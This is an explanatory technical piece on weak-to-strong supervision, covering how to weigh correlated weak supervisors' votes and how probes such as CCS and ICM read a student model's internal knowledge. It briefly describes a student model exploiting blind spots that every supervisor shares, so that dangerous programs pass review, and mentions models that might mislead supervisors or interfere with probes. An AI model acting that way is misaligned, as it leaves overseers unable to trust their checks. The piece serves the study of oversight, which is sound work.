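The student's own evidence is harder to weigh, because a student trained on these supervisors' labels is not independent of them. Training makes it less likely to contradict their unanimous labels, whether those labels are right or wrong. If it contradicts 40% of unanimous wrong labels and 5% of unanimous right ones, the likelihood ratio is 8, which is stronger evidence than the 5.7 above. If it contradicts only 20% of the wrong ones, the ratio is 4. An investigator without true labels cannot tell which ratio is closer to the actual one.

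### The Dawid–Skene model

The calculation also requires each supervisor's reliability. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating it from the votes alone. Their model gives each supervisor a confusion matrix, which records how often the supervisor chooses each answer for each true answer. For example, a supervisor might label 95% of safe programs safe but only 60% of unsafe programs unsafe. The main assumption is conditional independence, meaning that among cases with the same true answer, one supervisor's error doesn't change the probability of another's.

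The estimation loop takes the majority vote as a provisional truth and then repeats two steps:

1. Estimate how common each true answer is, and every supervisor's confusion matrix, as if the current guesses about the truth were correct.
2. Use these estimates to recompute the probability of each true answer in every case.

The second step applies Bayes' rule:

P(k is true, given the votes) ∝ p(k) × Π πⱼ(vote of supervisor j, given k)

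where p(k) is the share of cases whose true answer is k, and πⱼ is supervisor j's confusion matrix. The loop ends when the probabilities stop changing.

For example, take three supervisors who are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, on a two-answer task where errors are equally likely in both directions. Comparing each with the majority gives first estimates of 85%, 81% and 73%, which flatter the weaker two because each supervisor's own vote helped to decide the majority. With enough cases, further passes bring the estimates to the correct values. The first supervisor then outweighs the other two combined, by 9 to 3.5. A simple majority vote would be right on only 83% of cases, less often than the first supervisor alone. (Accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40% would fit the votes equally well, so the investigator also has to assume that the supervisors do better than chance.)

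The method can go badly wrong when supervisors share errors. In the shared-error example above, any two supervisors agree on 85% of cases. Independent supervisors who were each right 92% of the time would agree equally often, so the loop would estimate each supervisor's accuracy at 92%. It would then put the odds that a unanimous answer is right at about 1,500 to 1, when they are really 2.8 to 1. Even supervisors with no common source can violate the independence assumption, because they tend to err on the same cases when some cases are harder than others.

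Even so, the method often helps a little. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested it on 16 panels of four language models, one each from the GPT, Qwen, Llama and Phi families. On UltraFeedback (human preferences) and MMLU (exam questions), it beat majority voting in 31 of 32 comparisons, by at most 2.8 percentage points. However, *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier annotation studies in which majority voting beat Dawid–Skene when there were 10 to 20 fairly reliable annotators.

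### The effective number of votes

A simple formula gives a sense of how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If N supervisors have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent supervisors. With ρ = 0, every vote counts in full. With ρ = 1, the whole panel counts as one.

Three supervisors with an error correlation of ρ = 0.65, as in the example, count as 3/2.3, or about 1.3, independent votes. Their unanimous verdict then multiplies the odds by (7/3)^1.3, or about 3, while the student's factor of 5.7 is about 1.9 times as large. A correlation of about 0.23 would be enough for the student's factor to match theirs, and any higher correlation would favor the student. Adding more supervisors of the same kind would not change the result here, because the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/ρ, or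 about 1.5.

The formula is only a rough guide. It describes how fast the error shrinks when numerical estimates are averaged, and votes behave differently. The correlation between pairs of supervisors also does not determine how often all of them are wrong together. In the example, the formula gives a factor of 3 and the exact calculation gives 2.8, but the gap could be larger with bigger panels.

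To estimate ρ, an investigator has to separate shared errors from agreement that comes from being right. Two independent supervisors who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* corrects for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. CAPA normally compares the models' answer probabilities, but it can also use their chosen answers. When it uses chosen answers on a two-answer task and the supervisors are equally accurate, κ equals the correlation between their errors. For example, two supervisors with 70% accuracy should agree on 58% of cases if they err independently. If they agree on 75%, κ is 17/42, or about 0.4. Calculating κ requires the supervisors' true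 accuracy, so the investigator needs some labelled cases.

### How often language models share errors

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on Helm both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but shared errors affect a vote in the same way whatever their cause.

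Models' wrong answers agreed more often when the models shared a developer or a base architecture, and each factor added about 7 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Better supervisors may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in common. The listed developers can also be a poor guide to how similar two models are. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

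These figures describe which wrong option the models choose. A two-answer task has only one wrong option, so two supervisors that are both wrong on a case always agree, and the figure that matters is how often this happens.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found even more overlap among 15 newer models on 305 four-option questions. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote over all 15 reached an accuracy of 0.843, much better than the roughly 0.75 expected from a model picked at random but below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers conclude that voting does not help, but that is true only in comparison with the best model, and identifying that model required the true answers.

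The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infers that the group knows the answers but no unsupervised rule can extract them. This is weak evidence of knowledge, since 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The only unsupervised rule tested was majority voting. Some of the shared failures came from problems with the questions rather than misconceptions. Among the ten hardest questions, two required a document that the models had not seen, one was ambiguous, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. When a whole panel contradicts the student, the investigator should therefore also check the question.

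Weighting the votes corrects some of the errors that models share. Ai and colleagues looked at the MMLU questions where at least two of their four strongest models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17% of these questions, and a vote weighted by accuracies estimated from the models' agreement was right on 25%.

#### Numerical estimates and debate

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) applied the formula for effective votes to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Thirty answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.91 and were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59 and were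 equivalent to 1.65.

The errors were correlated because a model's typical answer to a question was often far from the truth. Repeated answers to the same question scattered independently around that typical answer, so averaging 30 of them reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If they had scattered around the truth instead, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% relative to teams made of a single model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they examined did significantly better than a team made only of the most accurate model. Among five-model mixtures, the members' average accuracy predicted the team's error almost perfectly, while the correlation between their errors barely predicted it. The models were small and did not reason at length, so larger ones may behave differently.

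Three rounds of debate, in which the models saw one another's answers and revised their own, reduced the spread of answers by 93% but did not change their shared error. An investigator should collect votes before the supervisors see one another's answers, because agreement reached through discussion may look like three votes but contain no more evidence than the original answers.

### Training a student on several supervisors

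Developers can also use several supervisors to produce better weak labels. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) build a panel whose members compensate for each other's errors, using a method based on AdaBoost, a standard way of combining weak classifiers. They first train a small model on easy questions with true answers. They then give more weight to the tokens it got wrong, train the next model on a sample drawn with those weights, and repeat. Each model's weight in the panel depends on how much better it predicts these tokens than the original pretrained model did. On hard questions without true answers, the panel writes each answer token by token from a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and the student trains on these answers.

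The students' performance improved by up to 3.2% on questions similar to the training data and by up to 2.4% on harder ones. But the method can only correct errors that appear on the easy questions, so the reweighting doesn't detect a misunderstanding that every member shares if it matters only on hard questions.

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the student learn how far its supervisors agree. For each case, the student predicts one positive number per answer, and these numbers determine each answer's probability and the strength of the evidence. Values of 8 and 2 give the first answer a probability of 80%, as do 0.8 and 0.2, but the larger values represent much stronger evidence. The student also trains on its own predictions, as in the confidence term of Burns and colleagues.

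The experiment used science questions with two possible answers. The supervisors were five small language models with accuracies between 69% and 73%, and the student's accuracy ceiling was 90%. With a single supervisor, the best student reached 84.3%. The table gives the student's accuracy with several supervisors.

| | Three supervisors | Five supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Training on all labels equally | 83.1% | 85.3% |
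| FlyingSquid | 82.5% | 85.5% |
| Bayesian method | 85.0% | 86.6% |

FlyingSquid estimates the supervisors' accuracies without true labels, much as Dawid–Skene does. It did about as well as weighting the supervisors equally, perhaps because their accuracies were so similar. The Bayesian method did better only when training also used the student's own predictions. Without them, all three methods reached about 83% with five supervisors.

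Cui and colleagues report that pairs of supervisors agreed on about 75% of the questions, and take this as a sign that their errors complement each other. But at accuracies near 70%, this level of agreement implies an error correlation of about 0.4, so the five supervisors count for roughly 1.9 votes. More labels still helped the student, though probably much less than five independent supervisors would have. Neither *EnsemW2S* nor the Bayesian study measured whether agreement among the supervisors separates the student's corrections from its mistakes. (*Trust Functions* includes agreement between two teachers as a baseline for its learned filter.)

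#### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the most useful

A student learns only some of its supervisor's errors, so a supervisor that is right 75% of the time but makes errors the student can easily learn may be worse than one that is right 70% of the time and errs at random. Li and Cai, who study linear students, give an example with two situations in which the supervisors have the same mean squared error of 5. The student's error is 6 when it can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error, and 3 when it can't.

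Cui and colleagues may have found an example on a second task, extracting details from spoken commands to a home assistant. The second most accurate supervisor produced the worst student, while the least accurate supervisor produced a better one. The gap between the two students was not much larger than the variation between training runs, so it may be due to chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* provides broader evidence. Across 12 pairs of models, the student gained more on tasks where its predictions before training were less similar to its supervisor's.

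Comparing supervisors' votes is not enough to find the most useful supervisors. Li and Cai show that disagreements reveal how each supervisor's error differs from the group's average error, but not the average error itself, which can affect the best weighting of the supervisors. A few true labels can supply the missing information. In Li and Cai's setting, the number of labels needed depends on the number of candidate supervisors and how their students' predictions differ, but not on the size of the student's representation.

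### The surprisingly popular rule

Every method described so far gives supervisors more weight when they agree with others. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a rule that can select a minority's answer. Each voter gives an answer and also predicts how the others will vote. The rule then selects the answer that is more popular than the voters predicted.

Suppose 65% of reviewers call a program safe and 35% call it unsafe because they recognise a well-disguised vulnerability. The first group expects 90% of reviewers to say "safe". The second group knows the vulnerability is easy to miss, so it expects 70% to say "safe". The average prediction is therefore 83% for "safe" and 17% for "unsafe". "Unsafe" receives 35% of the votes, more than predicted, so the rule selects it.

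The rule works here because those who know the right answer also know why others will get it wrong. Ai and colleagues tested a version for language models that estimated each model's expected vote from how often it gave an answer when another model gave a particular answer, instead of asking the models for predictions. On UltraFeedback, this version beat majority voting with 15 of the 16 panels. On MMLU, it lost with all 16, by up to 4.3 points. In predicting whether women would stay engaged with a maternal health programme, it lost by 13 points with one panel.

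They also prove that if models err independently and do better than chance, majority voting gives the right answer a larger expected lead than this version of the rule does. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in people. Another explanation is that frequencies averaged over all questions cannot capture what a minority knows about a particular question. Asking the models for predictions about each question would test the original rule more fairly.

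The rule cannot help when every supervisor votes "safe", because an answer with no votes cannot be more popular than predicted. The student could vote "unsafe" itself and predict that every supervisor will say "safe". But a student trained on the supervisors' labels may predict their votes accurately even when its own answer is wrong, so an accurate prediction would not show that it had noticed something they missed.

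### Blind spots that every supervisor shares

When all the weak supervisors make the same error, a student that answers correctly appears to be mistaken because it contradicts every one of them. If the student repeats their error, an investigator has no disagreement to examine. A mistake can also look like a correction when only some of the supervisors are wrong, because the student may contradict a correct weak label and be supported by other supervisors that share its error.

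Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader underestimated the accuracy of models better than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. It also overestimated the accuracy of weaker models that shared its errors. A panel of weak supervisors would probably underestimate a stronger student in the same way.

Training can make the problem worse. Suppose a student writes programs and developers reward it when all three supervisors approve. The supervisors cannot recognise one type of dangerous program and always approve it, while each independently approves 30% of the other dangerous programs. If this type makes up 10% of the student's dangerous programs, about 12% of its dangerous programs pass. Most of those that pass are of this type, so the reward reinforces it. If its share grows to 50%, about half of the dangerous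 programs pass. Using six supervisors would hardly change this, because the extra votes only catch errors that the panel was already likely to catch. A student that wanted to mislead its supervisors would also have reason to look for such cases.

Choosing a more diverse panel helps when errors come from a particular model's training, architecture or developer. It helps less with misconceptions common in the text all the models learned from. Adding weaker models for diversity can also lower accuracy. When Ai and colleagues added four weaker models to their four strongest, the accuracy of a majority vote on MMLU fell from 89.3% to 87.2%, and weighting the votes did not fully make up for the loss.

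Even very different supervisors will share an error if they all rely on the same misleading evidence. In ARC's example of the stolen diamond, a hundred people watching a hacked camera feed would all report that the diamond is safe. One person who can open the display case would be more useful than another hundred viewers. Similarly, a supervisor that runs a program and records what it sends over the network may catch an error that every supervisor reading the source code would miss.

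## Probes that read the student's internal states

When every weak supervisor misses the same vulnerability, the student may still have detected it. Whether code is dangerous affects what people write about it, so pretraining to predict that text may have taught the student to represent danger internally. Training on weak labels then rewards the student for answering "safe" wherever the supervisors would, but earlier steps in the computation that produces the answer may still represent the danger.

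A probe might detect from the student's activations whether its disagreement with a weak label is a correction or a mistake. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. If the probe tracks the truth, an investigator can use it to rank disagreements. It could also flag cases that comparing answers cannot reveal, where the student repeats the weak label although its activations indicate that the label is wrong.

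### What is true and what the supervisor would say

According to the literature on eliciting latent knowledge, a probe may find something other than what the student itself believes. ARC's human simulator, for example, predicts what a person would believe. Training on weak labels gives a student an even more direct incentive to represent its supervisor's opinion, because it rewards the student for reproducing that opinion. Wherever the supervisor is right, "the program is dangerous" and "the supervisor would call the program dangerous" are either both true or both false, so a probe could track either.

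In the earlier example, a student with 80% accuracy disagrees with a 70%-accurate supervisor on 20 of 100 cases and is right on 15 of them. A probe that tracks the truth matches the student's answer on those 15, while a probe that tracks the supervisor's opinion matches the supervisor's answer on all 20 and is right on only five. But the second probe is still right on 70% of all cases, so it could easily be mistaken for a fairly good truth probe.

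### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains a probe without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, base it on the idea that truth has a logical structure that few other features share. For instance, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The method has four steps:

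1. Turn each question into a pair of statements. "Is this program safe?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token.
3. Compute the average activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract them from each "Yes" text's activations. Do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word.
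4. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, choosing the weights that minimise a loss with two terms.

For a pair with probabilities p(yes) and p(no), the terms are

consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The table shows why the loss needs both.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
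| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Training needs both terms because a probe trained only for consistency could output 0.5 for every statement, and one trained only for confidence could label every statement false. After training, the probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no).

Burns, Ye and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about a passage. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained much more information than CCS found.

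Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a student that imitates errors. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that activations can still encode the right answer when the output is wrong, although a misleading prompt may change a model much less than training on thousands of weak labels.

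### The unresolved sign

The last two rows of the table have the same loss but opposite answers. CCS finds a direction that separates two groups of statements, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. In their evaluations, Burns, Ye and colleagues tried both possibilities and reported the more accurate one, which requires true labels.

One proposal is that conjunctions could in principle show whether a probe tracks the truth or the supervisor's opinion. "A and B" is true only if both parts are, so joined statements should be true less often than single ones. But a supervisor would also accept "A and B" less often than A alone, so this check would not distinguish the two possibilities.

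An investigator might instead choose the sign that makes the probe agree with most of the weak labels. If the probe tracks the truth perfectly and the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the correct sign agrees with 70% of the labels, so the rule chooses it. On a harder set of programs, the supervisor might be right only 45% of the time. The correct sign would then agree with only 45% of the labels, so the rule would choose the wrong sign and the probe would be wrong on every case.

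The rule also biases the results towards the supervisor in a less obvious way. CCS can find different directions from different random starting points. If the investigator picks the probe that agrees most with the weak labels, a probe that reproduces the supervisor's opinion scores 100% and beats a perfect truth probe, which scores 70%. If the investigator chooses a probe's sign using only the cases where the student and supervisor disagree, the rule guarantees that the probe will side with the supervisor on most of them. Choosing the sign by agreement with the student would favour the student in the same way.

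A few true labels avoid this circularity. If a probe with the correct sign is right 80% of the time, a majority vote over 21 randomly chosen labelled cases picks that sign about 99.9% of the time. However, people can supply true labels only for cases they can check, and on those cases a careful person's opinion matches the truth.

### Principal components and salience

A simpler method does nearly as well as CCS. It takes the difference between the normalised "Yes" and "No" activations for each question, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Each question is classified by which side of zero its difference falls on along that direction but, as with CCS, the method does not determine which side means "Yes".

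*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation that PCA on the paired statements is 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. PCA has no consistency or confidence term, so the success of CCS may owe less to the logic of negation than to the use of paired statements whose most salient remaining difference happened to be truth. A feature is more salient when the model represents it more prominently, which makes it easier for an unsupervised method to find.

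### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) also tries to draw out what a model knows without labels, but it uses the model's answer probabilities instead of a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. The score of a set is

score = α × Σ log P(label, given its question and all the other labelled cases) − contradictions

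The sum measures mutual predictability. It is high if the model would confidently predict each label when shown all the others as examples. Contradictions are pairs of labels that cannot both hold, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Because α usually starts at 50, contradictions have little effect on the score, so the algorithm also repairs them directly.

Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels. It then picks another case, assigns the label that the model considers most likely given the existing ones, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and usually rejects those that lower it, becoming stricter as the search continues. Because it can also relabel earlier cases, accuracy fell only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong.

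Unlike CCS, ICM has a way to choose between a set of labels and its exact reverse. In one of the paper's examples, the model judges statements such as "honesty is more harmless than lying". Reversing every label would introduce no contradictions, but the model already associates the word "harmless" with honesty, so the reversed labels would be less probable.

The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on ICM's labels, compared with CCS and with fine-tuning on labels from outside the model. The CCS figures use the best layer and the better sign.

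| | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (checking maths solutions) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Alpaca (which reply is better) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |

On another task, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM and training on true labels both reached about 80% accuracy, while human judges reached 60%. This is encouraging for weak-to-strong training because the model outperformed its potential supervisors. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data may have included some of the benchmarks, but they think this is unlikely to explain the results overall.

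One test of ICM's limits used an imagined person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. In each generated pair of poems, only one mentioned the sun, and the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model had no information about the preference and could not infer it from the internal coherence of its judgments.

A supervisor's intended concept can be just as arbitrary. If a company forbids a library for legal reasons, a reviewer will rightly label programs that use it "unacceptable", and a student that judges programs by quality will disagree. ICM's labels would probably match the student's, even though the student is wrong in every one of these disagreements.

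ICM may also confirm misconceptions. Models prompted with ICM's labels did much better than models prompted with equally accurate labels that contained random errors. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, the errors in those labels probably fit it too, and a student with the same misunderstanding would make the same errors.

### Using a reading on a disagreement

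Suppose the supervisor labels a program "safe", the student answers "unsafe", and the investigator has a CCS probe whose sign is correct. The investigator runs the student on the "Yes" and "No" versions of "Is this program safe?" and applies the probe. If the probe gives "safe" a probability of 0.2, it gives the student's answer 0.8. The investigator can rank all the disagreements by the probability the probe gives the student's answer.

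The probe's reading and the student's confidence are not independent evidence because both come from the same computation, so whatever misled the student could also mislead the probe. If the probe reads the last layer, its input is the same activations the student uses to compute its answer probabilities.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 disagreements are corrections and 40 are mistakes. The student is confident in 45 of the corrections and 10 of the mistakes, so confidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. The probe favours the student at the same rates in each group, so its likelihood ratio is also 3. The table shows which disagreements pass both tests in two cases: when the signals are independent given the true answer, and when they largely overlap.

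| | Corrections that pass | Mistakes that pass | Share of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Both, independent | About 34 | 2 or 3 | 93% |
| Both, overlapping | 42 | 9 | 82% |

In the last row, the probe adds nothing to the student's confidence, even though it separates corrections from mistakes just as well when used alone.

A probe on an earlier layer may overlap less with the student's confidence. Burns, Ye and colleagues report that CCS sometimes works best on a network's middle layers and can work even when the model's outputs are not very informative. But they did not test a student trained on weak labels or measure accuracy where a student disagrees with its supervisor, so it is an open question how much a probe would add to the confidence signal in those cases.

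### Probes that found an opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in experiments that unsupervised probes can find a salient feature other than truth. They also proved that a probe can reach a CCS loss of 0 by tracking any feature that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a program's name begins with a vowel. The probe gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for questions in one group and the reverse for the other, so every pair is perfectly consistent and confident. Whether the supervisor labelled the program safe is also such a feature, so a probe that tracks the supervisor's labels can fit the loss as well as one that tracks the truth.

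The proof shows that such a probe exists, but training may not find it. A linear probe may be unable to express the feature, or may learn a different one. The researchers therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. On the unmodified reviews, CCS, PCA and k-means (a standard clustering method) all identified the sentiment well.

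They then added a randomly chosen word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means now sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. The activations still encoded sentiment, but less prominently.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was positive or negative at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

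In a third experiment, the prompt explained Alice's general position on a topic-classification task, in the same words every time, and the model had to work out her opinion on each article. On articles about companies, where her view differed from the truth, almost half of the CCS probes learned her view.

This last result comes closest to the human simulator, because the probes found an opinion that the model had inferred. It also helps explain why CCS withstood the misleading prompts described earlier. Their wrong answers to other questions encouraged errors, but didn't describe anyone whose view of the current question the model could represent. A weak supervisor has a view of every case, and the student has trained on many examples of that view. The supervisor's opinion may be even more salient in the student than Alice's was in Chinchilla, though the experiments did not test this.

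One proposed remedy is to remove the distracting feature before training the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) extends the normalisation step of CCS by grouping pairs with similar activations and subtracting each group's average, which removes whatever distinguishes the groups. The next most salient feature may still be something other than truth.

### Tests under less favourable conditions

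*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have usually tested these methods on datasets that make the methods look good, in which truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer the model can determine. The paper removes these advantages one at a time.

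Most of its experiments use Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The methods include CCS, PCA and bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which is related to ICM but takes less compute. In bootstrapped few-shot prompting, the model labels some examples and then uses them as a guide to label more. Another method, easy-to-hard probing, trains a probe on true labels from a much easier task, in this case judging whether one number is larger than another.

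#### Salient distractions

The first test gives the model a mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers added a line in which the user is unsure but reports a professor's answer, which matches one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that agreement with the professor is more salient to the model than either change in style. The cluster normalisation described above did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA.

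The second test uses political statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, which is unrelated to correctness. Every method mostly found political leaning when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing. When the prompt was instead about factual correctness, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better than correctness, so an investigator who read only the prompt would have wrongly believed that the probe measured correctness.

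Similarly, when the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments, the predictions of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. These features were already in the data, unlike "Banana" and "Shed", so their effect is harder to dismiss as artificial.

#### Mostly safe training data

Real collections of programs may contain very few dangerous ones, which interferes with the normalisation step of CCS and PCA. Suppose one activation is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. In a balanced collection, its average over the "Yes" statements is 0, so subtracting the average changes nothing. If 99% of programs are safe, the average over "Yes, it is safe" is 0.98. After subtraction, the activation is 0.02 for safe programs and −1.98 for dangerous ones. Its variance is about 0.04, compared with 1 in the balanced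 collection. Many other features can then vary more than this one, and PCA will pick one of them. If every program is safe, subtraction removes the feature entirely.

Canavan and colleagues found this effect on mathematics solutions, where CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the training examples were correct, but as well as usual or better when all were incorrect. The simple calculation predicts the same loss in both cases, so it can't be the whole explanation.

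Another test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. With training data that was 99% or 100% safe, no method that learned from these sequences reached an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not learn from them, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama but only 0.67 with the smaller version. The data contain a possible shortcut, because a weaker model wrote some of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

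The same problem could arise if an investigator trained a probe only on disagreements, using the question "Is the student's answer right?" The share of true statements would then be q, the share of corrections. If the student were right in 95% of its disagreements, the training data would be badly unbalanced, and the investigator would not know it.

#### Questions without a determinate answer

The third test mixes mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give high or low scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the value judgements. The researchers measured this as

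relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all scores

with equal numbers of both kinds. The result is close to 1 if only the mathematics scores vary, and 0.5 if both kinds of score have the same distribution. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If both kinds have the same average score, 60% means that the scores on value judgements still vary two-thirds as much as those on mathematics.

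CCS failed differently, separating the examples by the dataset they came from. The researchers admit that the mixture of datasets is unrealistic and probably encouraged this. The general result still matters for disagreements about an unsettled concept, because a probe may confidently classify them as corrections or mistakes when they are neither.

#### Partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more reliable. They combined up to 256 random probes or principal components, hoping that several would capture some of the truth. They also used easy examples with true labels, either to weight the members of such an ensemble or as an extra term in the CCS loss. Both approaches sometimes helped. For example, ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that did not favour political leaning over factual correctness. But none of the combinations worked reliably across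 all three challenges.

The results may even be too favourable to the unsupervised probes, because the researchers used true labels to make two choices. They gave each probe whichever sign produced the better AUROC, and they chose the layer by how well CCS did on the original mathematics problems. They did not test models trained on weak labels, or models that might deliberately interfere with a probe. On a real task without true labels, an investigator could not detect these failures, because a probe that tracks political leaning gives scores that look just like those of a working probe.

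### Probes trained on true labels from elsewhere

Unsupervised methods may find whatever is most salient, so an investigator can use true labels from another task to specify what the probe should find. P(IK) does this for the student, and *Trust Functions* does it for the weak supervisor by estimating from the supervisor's activations whether each weak label is correct.

The supervisor first answers questions whose correct answers are known. A small neural network, the trust function, receives the supervisor's last-layer activations at the last token of each answer and learns to predict whether the answer is right. The researchers then use it to score the supervisor's answers to a different set of questions and train the student only on the answers with the highest scores.

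The main AUROCs are 0.92 for general knowledge, 0.83–0.84 for mathematics and 0.91 for chess puzzles. For general knowledge, the trust function was trained on MMLU and tested on labels for five other sets of multiple-choice questions. The 0.92 is an average over those five sets, and the results differ widely between them.

| | Supervisor: Qwen3-0.6B | Supervisor: OLMo2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
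| ARC-Easy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Social IQa | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The near-perfect figures are suspicious. On average, the trust function did better on these benchmarks after training on MMLU than after training on the benchmarks themselves (0.92 against 0.82). The researchers attribute this to the size of MMLU's training data, which they put at 100,000 examples. But MMLU comes with an auxiliary training set of about that size, which includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. If the trust function was trained on that set, it may already have seen many of the test questions with their answers. SciQ and Social IQa are probably better tests of how well it transfers.

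The paper compares trust functions with confidence and agreement by training the student on the labels each method selects and measuring its accuracy. It does not give AUROCs for confidence or agreement. The table shows average accuracy on the five general-knowledge benchmarks for the largest student in each family.

| Method of selecting weak labels | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
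| Supervisor's confidence | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Supervisor's confidence, with five examples in its prompt | 77.9% | 86.5% |
| Agreement between two supervisors | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| (True labels) | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The trust function came first in both columns, but among the Qwen students its lead over confidence with examples was small. Any overlap between training and test questions would also have helped it here. In the chess results, which don't depend on MMLU, the trust function beat selection by confidence for seven of the eight students.

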